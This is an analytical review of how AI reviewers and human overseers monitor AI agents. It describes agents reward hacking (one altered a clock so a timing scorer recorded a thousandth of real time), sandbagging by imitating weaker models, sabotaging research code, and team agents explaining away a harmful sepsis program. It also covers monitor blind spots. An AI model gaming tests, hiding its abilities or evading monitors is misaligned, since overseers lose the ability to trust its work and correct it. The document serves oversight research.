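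These agents can discover situations that no designer imagined, which is a form of adaptive capacity. But they look for misbehaviour that somebody has already described. If nobody has thought of a kind of failure, the agents have no criteria for it and no reason to search for it, so people still have to notice and describe it.

### What AI reviewers catch in labelled transcripts

To test an AI reviewer, researchers need records of agents whose behaviour somebody has already judged. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) provides 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research problems, including 103 cases in which agents cheated without being prompted to. METR found no natural cases of sandbagging, in which a model hides its ability or deliberately does badly. It instead produced examples by telling a model to sabotage its work and having another model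 remove mentions of the instruction from the transcript.

METR estimated that its staff could cope with false alarms on about 5% of harmless transcripts. At that rate, the best AI reviewers of 2025 caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. In one miss, an agent asked to make a program faster changed the clock so that the scoring program would record a thousandth of the real time. The reviewer gave this transcript a suspicion score of zero and wrote that the agent had not manipulated the timing.

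In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test a year later with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the best reviewers caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Reviewers had therefore become much better at detecting reward hacking but had hardly improved at detecting sandbagging. The newer models may have seen some of these transcripts in training, since METR had published many of them.

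The 80% figure probably overstates how well AI reviewers detect sandbagging, because the sandbagging was often obvious. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to sabotage the task. When METR hid this reasoning, the reviewers caught less of the sandbagging. METR expects that real sandbagging could be impossible to detect from a single transcript, because a strong model imitating a weak one would appear to make ordinary mistakes.

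Two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that different instructions would have prevented the refusals, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. A refusal is at least easy to notice, but a company that upgraded its reviewer to a newer model could suddenly have no working reviewer, and would then need people who could take over.

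### A million transcripts

These catch rates look less impressive when bad behaviour is rare. Suppose a company's agents produce a million transcripts, of which 1,000 are bad, and the reviewer catches 80% of the bad ones while flagging 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 800 bad transcripts and 49,950 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged transcripts would be bad.

| | Bad | Harmless | Total |
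|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 49,950 | 50,750 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 949,050 | 949,250 |
| All transcripts | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one flag in 63 is real, and someone has to read every flagged transcript to find out which. At ten minutes each, this would take almost 8,500 hours, or a week's work for more than 200 people. Ten minutes is probably too low an estimate, since transcripts can run to millions of words. So many false alarms are likely to cause the same approval fatigue as a stream of harmless permission requests.

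The company could set the reviewer to flag fewer cases. If it flagged 0.1% of harmless transcripts and still caught half of the bad ones, it would raise about 1,500 flags, a third of them correct, but miss 500 bad transcripts. METR found that its reviewers still had much room for improvement when only a few false alarms were acceptable.

Hall and Thompson reach a similar conclusion. They think the models they tested are unsuitable where it is vital to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is. Estimating this also becomes difficult when the behaviour is rare. If one transcript in a thousand were bad, and the company assumed a false-alarm rate of 5% when the reviewer's true rate was 5.1%, it would estimate 2.3 bad transcripts in a thousand. The method works much better for behaviour that occurs in one transcript in ten.

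Another option is to have a second AI reviewer check the flags. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would reduce 50,750 flags to about 3,140, of which 640, or about one in five, would be real. A small team could manage that number. But if the second reviewer raised the same false alarms as the first, the number of flags would not fall, so the plan depends on whether AI models make different mistakes.

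### Models that make the same mistakes

Models from different companies share more errors than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one set of questions, with 71 models, the pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On another set, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

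Models from the same developer shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they had different developers and designs. Using a reviewer from another company may therefore help less as models improve.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the same tendency with a score that corrects for accuracy, since two good models will agree often simply because both are right. In its simplest form, the score is

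(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they should both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, for an expected agreement of 82%. If they were instead both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, the score would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A score of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Goel and colleagues refined the score by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and accounting for how likely each model was to give each answer.

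Among 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike. AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, though the Llama model was more accurate.

This matters most when a developer uses one model both to do the work and to review it, as OpenAI does in code review. However, these studies used multiple-choice questions and older models. Some shared errors may also come from questions with a tempting wrong answer that would mislead people too.

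The study by Shi and colleagues included people as well as models. The correlation between a person's errors and a model's was 0.41, while that between Claude Sonnet's errors and Gemini's was 0.60. Someone who always chose the correct answer when it was available would have been right 78% to 79% of the time when choosing between a person and a model, but 75% when choosing between the two models. The human committees were less accurate than either model, so their value came from making different mistakes. This is stronger evidence that overseers should differ from one another, a weaker claim that resilience theory allows, than that only people can handle surprises.

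Carro and colleagues found that using different models also helps when AI judges discuss a case. Panels of seven judges drawn from a pool of five models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion, while panels of seven copies of one model fell slightly. In the identical panels, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one. Discussion among identical reviewers may therefore lead them to drop a correct suspicion.

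### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Agents can also behave less safely in a team than alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Doing both was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Either one agent did the whole job or a manager agent divided it among eight others.

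Programs written by teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than programs written by single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, but only one to five points with the two weakest models. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from how one agent behaves.

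The researchers trace much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished program on real data less often, so they less often noticed that it was missing patients. When they did notice, they more often explained the problem away or treated it as another agent's job. Differences in whether anyone tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but less of the gap on the news task.

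Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Naming one agent as safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any part of it, worked better. The most reliable arrangement combined this lead with a written safety specification from the manager. The study covers only Anthropic's models, and another Claude model judged from the transcripts whether agents had taken responsibility.

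The failed reviews suggest that adding AI reviewers does not ensure that anyone is watching the whole system. But the safety lead that succeeded was also an AI agent. It succeeded because it had clear responsibility and the authority to act, which human overseers also need. The experiment is therefore evidence that an AI agent can fill such a role, at least when the danger is known beforehand.

### The case that machines can adapt

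Defenders of AI reviewers can reasonably argue that these systems have several kinds of adaptive capacity that people lack. They can reason about a command that no rule mentions, and they do not get tired over a long session. If the workload suddenly increases, a company can run a thousand more copies within minutes, which no hospital can do with nurses. AI reviewers also improve with each new model, as the results on reward hacking show, whereas each new human reviewer has to learn the job from scratch.

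These advantages are large when the problem is saturation, as in the METR investigation, but matter less when the problem is recognising a new kind of failure. The crucial claim is that AI reviewers can reason about unfamiliar cases, and few experiments have tested it on failures absent from the reviewers' instructions and training.

METR's test does not do so, since it told the reviewers which kind of misbehaviour to look for. The AI Security Institute came somewhat closer in an exercise where one team trained models to hide their abilities, known as sandbagging, and another tried to identify them. The models imitated weaker ones so well that their answers gave no obvious hints, and prompts designed to make them admit to sandbagging failed. Methods that read the models' internal workings were more promising. The exercise tested the investigators against an inventive opponent, but they still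 knew they were looking for sandbagging.

*Research sabotage in ML codebases* sets a more open task, in which an auditor receives a research paper and its code and estimates the likelihood of sabotage. In one example, the saboteur changed which animals an experiment used and cut its training data from 10,000 samples to 1,000, which reversed the main finding. Each change could pass for an ordinary research decision, so the auditor has to understand the experiment, not just recognise a forbidden act. However, half of the codebases are sabotaged, and an auditor who expects that rate may be much more alert than one who meets sabotage once in a thousand cases.

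The tests also lack a fair comparison with people. METR used human judgements as the correct answers, so its results cannot show how many bad transcripts an ordinary human reviewer would catch in the same time, or whether an AI reviewer would notice something that all the people had missed. In a better test, one team would invent new kinds of failure and hide them among many harmless records. Experienced human reviewers and AI reviewers would then search the same records without knowing what to look for. The team would count the failures each group caught and also those that only one group caught, because a company that removed its human reviewers would miss the failures only they could find.

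## Measures meant to keep people able to intervene

Keeping people alongside AI reviewers helps only if those people can still recognise a failure and act on it. The evidence that automation weakens this ability is uneven, but some loss seems likely where people do little except watch and approve. Researchers have proposed many ways to prevent this loss. Airports and airlines have used a few for years, but most have no track record with AI agents.

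### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell and colleagues update Bainbridge's argument. They argue that overseers who delegate work to agents lose practice at weighing evidence and fall back on shortcuts. They cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

Their main addition is a feedback loop that arises because developers train models partly on human approval. A tired overseer may approve a plan because it reads fluently, and if the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour fluent plans over sound ones. Later versions then produce confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next overseer less careful. An agent could also learn which failures people tend to miss.

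Data support some links in this chain. People approve more readily as a session goes on, and experiments have found that they prefer models that agree with them. The evidence that people lose skill is weaker. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists one contested field study of colonoscopy in Poland, the example of aviation, and some small or correlational findings. Critics of the Polish study point out that the doctors' detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which would be surprising if they had really lost skill.

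The link between tired people's approvals and worse agents is an inference. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and cite no case in which it has happened. They also note that developers are moving towards feedback from AI. That would weaken the loop, because fewer human approvals would enter training, but it would also remove a human check. The slogan is slightly overstated, since most of the evidence concerns people using AI to do a task, and overseeing an agent can be a form of practice. For example, experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than beginners do.

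One of three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as a long plan unfolds. This difference is real, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt. Their other evidence is personal accounts and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, which is weak support for a claim about overseers.

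*AI Watchdog* (2026) partly accepts the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but argues that an explanation helps only a person who studies it, and can increase misplaced trust. This is the paper's best-supported reply to an objection. It cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

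The remaining objection is that well-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Defenders of human oversight answer that nobody has demonstrated such alignment, that current regulations require oversight anyway, and that approval from worn-out raters is a poor basis for training aligned AI. These are good reasons to keep oversight for now, though a legal requirement does not show that the oversight works. None of them addresses the more immediate challenge that AI reviewers already catch many dangers that people miss.

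### The main measures

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty remedies. The table covers the most important ones and adds spare staff for surges, which is not on their list.

| Measure | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Regular unaided work | Lower output during practice | Comparisons of pilots with more and less practice |
| Rotation | Newcomers lack current knowledge | Studies of airport screeners' attention, but little on the best shift length |
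| Planted errors | Staff morale and some risk of real harm | Routine use at airports |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Time | Several experiments, with mixed results |
| Fewer, better-chosen approvals | People see less routine work | Usage figures, but no trial |
| Spare staff for surges | Wages for people who look idle | Field observation only |

They also propose monitoring the overseers. A company could track whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. The second measure is new and untested. Both are workplace surveillance, and reviewers who know they are being timed can leave a window open for longer without reading it.

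No measure will do much if the company rewards only output. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend dropping productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and not letting people oversee work if they benefit from its approval.

### Flying by hand

Aviation has the most developed system for maintaining a skill that automation has made people rarely use. Pilots at three large airlines flew by hand for less than five minutes per flight on average, according to *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from RASG-PA, a regional air safety group for the Americas.

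The binding American rule, in the eCFR's *Pilots*, requires airline pilots to practise certain manoeuvres in an advanced simulator. Every 24 months, they must fly by hand at low speed, without reliable airspeed readings, and through an instrument departure and arrival, and must recover from a full stall and other upsets. Every 36 months, they must practise recovering from a bounced landing.

The FAA's non-binding guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), recommends that pilots be able to fly an entire flight by hand and that airlines encourage them to practise on ordinary flights when conditions allow. The FAA warns that many standard exercises are too familiar to pilots to measure their underlying skill. It suggests adding surprises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the usual aids. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific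 evidence supports the number, so even aviation has no agreed amount of practice.

Some evidence suggests that the practice works. RASG-PA describes a simulator study of 126 airline pilots by Haslbeck and Hoermann, in which short-haul pilots, who take off and land more often, flew a precision approach more accurately than long-haul pilots. Among long-haul pilots with at least a few thousand flight hours, recent practice seemed to matter more than total hours. The pilots were not randomly assigned to routes, so other differences may have contributed. RASG-PA also cites a review in which pilots regained up to 75% of their proficiency after as little as five minutes of practice. That is encouraging for planned handovers, but an emergency may not allow five minutes. The Boeing 747 pilots tested by Casner and colleagues also had more trouble with thinking tasks than with steering.

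Permission to practise without automation is not always enough. RASG-PA urges airlines to counter pilots' fear that they will be punished if the flight-data system records a less precise flight. A programmer who writes code without an agent for a day could similarly worry if a dashboard counts completed changes.

With AI, alternating between assisted and unaided work is still mostly a recommendation, as in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026). *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment on a related remedy, feedback that helps people decide when to hand work to an assistant. People who received this feedback did about as well on a later test without AI as people who had never had the assistant, so it may prevent some of the loss of skill while letting people keep using the assistant.

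### Seventy-two hours without AI

A more demanding proposal applies the same idea to whole institutions. A hospital or chemical plant would have to show that it could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and at short notice. An operator's formal right to switch the AI off would be of little use unless staff had rehearsed what to do afterward.

A chemical plant would first list what triggers a switch to manual operation, such as corrupted sensor data, readings close to an emergency limit, or an operator's sense that something is off. Console operators could then turn off the AI without waiting for a distant technical team. The plant would set a target time for regaining stable control, perhaps 30 minutes, and time its staff to see whether they meet it. Everyone would know beforehand which displays and alarms stop working when the AI is off. Afterwards, the plant would turn the AI back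 on only to give advice, while people ran the plant and compared that advice with their own decisions.

No trial data support the proposal. Its main illustration is a hypothetical exercise in which staff at a distillation column expect to stabilise it within 15 to 30 minutes and find that it could take considerably longer. Such an underestimate is plausible, but only a drill at a real plant could show how large it is.

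Aviation's rules are narrower and have been used for decades. They require individual pilots to be tested on named manoeuvres, mostly in a simulator where mistakes are harmless, but do not require an airline to fly for three days without autopilots. Testing a whole institution could reveal problems that testing individuals would not, such as too few staff on the night shift or a department that depends on another department's AI. It would also cost far more and could harm patients or damage equipment, so an institution would probably have to begin with simulations and short, partial drills.

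AI developers could not follow the rule literally. At Anthropic, for example, engineers already cannot read everything their agents write. But a developer can usually pause its agents, whereas a hospital has to keep treating patients. A more useful drill would be to turn off the AI reviewers for a few days, slow the agents enough for people to check their work, and see what those people caught.

### What airport screening offers

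The best evidence on planted errors comes from baggage screening. Many airports use software that occasionally projects a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Because real weapons are rare, screeners get little feedback and are more likely to miss them. The projected images make threats appear more often and show which screeners miss them. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners who miss too many, and those screeners must pass a test before they return.

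*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected an average of 88% of the fake threat images projected into their X-ray scans. But when 51 screeners judged a sample of these images, they rated 34% as showing a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This figure was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. Screeners may recognise some fakes without searching for a weapon, so the 88% could overstate how many real weapons they would find. Airports have shown that planted errors can work as a routine test, but the study did not measure how much they improve detection.

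Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose something similar for AI advice. An investigator secretly adds a mistake to the advice, and the user passes the drill by rejecting it. The mistake has to be one the user would have avoided working alone, since the aim is to find people who follow the AI when their own judgement is better. Hunter and colleagues compare these drills to the fake scam emails that companies send their staff, and report no trial data of their own.

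These drills carry risks, which their proposers acknowledge. Someone might act on the false advice before the investigator steps in. Staff may become anxious, distrust good advice, or switch to an unmonitored AI. Doctors might need the power to suspend a drill during an emergency, and in nuclear command, drills should never happen outside a training environment.

Drills on approvals for coding agents would carry less risk. A developer could insert a fake dangerous command into the queue and make sure it never runs, even if the user approves it. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers worked on the same principle. A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of one person's catch rate. Someone who catches 18 out of 20 could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The results would be more reliable for a whole team, or for one person over many months. Like tests of AI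 reviewers, the drills cover only foreseen kinds of failure.

Airports also rotate their screeners. The EU limits each session at the X-ray screen to 20 minutes. However, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that little is known about how performance changes over time. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter on security research, describes a study in which detection fell by 2% after ten minutes under a high workload, then declined at an increasing rate.

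Rotation works for baggage screening because screeners can judge each bag separately. Someone who takes over halfway through a coding agent's session has missed the context that explains the next request. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in early for this reason. Companies that oversee agents would do better to change reviewers between sessions, or to have people alternate between working with AI and doing the same work without it.

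### Judging before the machine does

People who see an AI's answer before forming their own view tend to favour that answer. One remedy is to make them record their view before they see the answer. This is a cognitive forcing technique, which means it interrupts the habit of accepting an answer without thinking.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Gajos tested three such techniques on 199 people. They reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's answer did, but the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. But *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 participants predicted violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing techniques failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations in that experiment, and they worked least well for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the most help.

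A 2026 experiment is closer to the oversight of agents because participants reviewed an AI's plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some to do both, while a control group did neither.

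Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Using both prompts was no better than using that prompt alone, and may have been worse. But participants found the question about changing a step more helpful, so a company that chose a prompt by asking its users might pick the less effective one. The tasks involved writing, and a plan to change a live database may be harder to question.

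Radiologists face a similar choice. They can read a scan alone before seeing the AI's marks, or see the marks from the start. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide for radiologists, reports that several studies found the second method faster, with only slightly worse performance. Judging first therefore takes longer and may bring little immediate benefit, but a short comparison of accuracy doesn't measure the value of practice or of independent readings. Judging first is too slow for hundreds of permission requests, but it would suit consequential decisions and random samples of the rest.

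### Fewer approvals and more slack

If people judge badly when requests arrive every few seconds, a company can send them fewer requests. It can set firm limits within which an agent acts freely, require explicit approval for actions that cannot be undone, and let the agent finish a coherent piece of work before a person reviews it as a batch. Claude Code's users already question plans more than single commands, but no trial has yet compared batch review with approval of each step. Batch review also comes too late to prevent an irreversible step within the batch.

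*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) suggests how to divide decisions between people and software in critical infrastructure. Software can balance the load on a power grid in milliseconds without anyone's approval. People supervise routine maintenance and can take over, and they must approve high-consequence steps such as reconnecting a service after a failure. In a crisis, people set the goals and limits. The scheme is sensible, but it depends on someone recognising that a routine task has turned into a crisis.

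A company can keep the time that automation frees as a reserve instead of cutting staff. This is the only measure here that deals directly with saturation. The evidence for it consists of cases such as the overcrowded emergency department and Waymo's backlog during the power cut, and nobody has run a trial. Any manager who looks at how busy people are will see what the reserve costs.

One way to reduce that cost is to give reserve staff work they can drop at short notice when cases pile up. In quiet hours they can recheck random samples or solve problems without AI, which also keeps up the skills they will need.

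### Machines that people can redirect

All of these measures are meant to keep people able to do a job that the machines have made difficult. Woods would change the machines instead, so that people can foresee what an agent will do next and redirect it in time.

The main tool is what he calls a "What's Next diagram", which shows what each piece of software is about to do, given everything else that is happening. A programmer can learn from an ordinary log that an agent has deleted a folder. The diagram might show that the agent will reach the customer database in three steps unless a test fails first, so the programmer could steer the agent elsewhere instead of repairing damage afterwards.

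Woods also wants machines to hand over control before they reach their limits. AI tools can hand over control as late and abruptly as the cockpit systems that Rayo and colleagues studied. When Codex interrupts an agent after three refusals in a row, the user suddenly has to deal with a problem that has been growing. A more gradual design might narrow the agent's permissions after the first refusal, show the user the disputed action after the second, and stop the agent after the third.

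Developers usually test an agent alone, but Woods would test people and agents together by disrupting their work and observing how well they coordinate and whether they can resume afterwards. In one such study, according to his slides, AI help had both good and bad effects as problems became harder, and explanations from the AI did not improve joint performance.

The autopilot simulations by Eraslan and colleagues give the handover idea some support. The diagrams are less mature, and Woods acknowledges that only custom examples exist, with no tools that work at scale. Language models also make prediction harder, because an agent may change its plan after reading a single file, and its stated reasoning does not always reflect what drives its actions. A diagram based on an agent's queued commands and permissions would be more trustworthy than one based on its description of its plan, but the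 person looking at it would still have to recognize that the next step was a mistake.

### Practising the wrong skill

A serious objection to much of this is that AI agents may come to write software or do research in ways that people cannot follow. An engineer who codes by hand every Friday would then stay good at coding by hand but might be no better at judging the agents. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adds that a person and an AI together are often more capable than before, even if the person alone may be less so. On that view, it makes little sense to spend money training people for work they will never again do alone.

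The objection is strong against practice that only repeats the old job, but weaker against practice in forming an explanation, testing it and dropping it when it fails. The engineers at the 2017 workshop worked this way on faults they had never seen. The FAA makes a similar argument for manual flying, which it defends partly as the foundation for a pilot's other technical skills. It is not known whether writing code by hand prepares anyone to diagnose a misbehaving agent. Investigating failed agent runs without AI help seems more likely to work, because it exercises the skill that overseers will use.

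If people can no longer understand the work, they would still need the authority to stop it. Sharma and Pursiainen describe a "human-in-command" arrangement, in which people set the goals, the safety limits and the point at which a case must come back to them. They also point to safety devices that contain no AI. The EU's AI Act calls, where appropriate, for limits that a system cannot override. Gaube, Langer and colleagues stress in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that overseers must be able to recognize when to act and have enough control to change what happens. People who are responsible but lack that control provide only an illusion of oversight.

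Overseers who see only what the AI reports can make little use of their authority to intervene. They therefore need information that does not pass through the agents or their reviewers, such as raw logs, bank balances or physical measurements. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking agents' summaries against the raw record of their actions. People could do this for a small random sample even when they cannot read everything.

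People overseeing AI reviewers also need to know how those reviewers fail. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. In each of the seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A person who knew this could spend their limited time looking for missing information. The experiment did not count false alarms or test whether people would have found the seven errors. Newer systems may also have different weaknesses, so this knowledge needs regular updating.

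Sharma and Pursiainen think people are worth relying on in this reduced role because they are better than AI at interpreting context, weighing values and seeing a problem in a new way. Sharma and Pursiainen base this on research into crises, not on tests against current AI models, and they admit that stress and too much information impair human judgement. Mitchell and colleagues are less willing to let people lose knowledge of the work itself, and warn of organisations where nobody understands the work well enough to oversee it. Byrnes expects advanced AI to act too fast for people to follow. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight may sometimes be impossible and leave open what should happen then.

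How much a person needs to understand before halting the agents depends partly on what halting them costs. Let *C* be that cost and *H* the cost of a failure that halting would prevent. Halting is worthwhile if the probability of the failure is greater than *C* / *H*. If an afternoon's halt costs $100,000 and the failure would cost $10 million, a 1% chance is enough. An overseer who cannot follow the agents' work might still notice what looks like a 1% chance of a serious problem, if some independent information gives a reason for suspicion.

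If a hospital or power grid depends on AI so heavily that stopping it would cost $5 million, the threshold rises to 50%, and the same overseer would have to be nearly sure before stopping it. Being able to work without AI for a few days lowers *C*, the cost of stopping, so institutions can stop the AI on a weaker suspicion. That gives them a reason to practise doing tasks without AI, even if the practice teaches people nothing about judging it.
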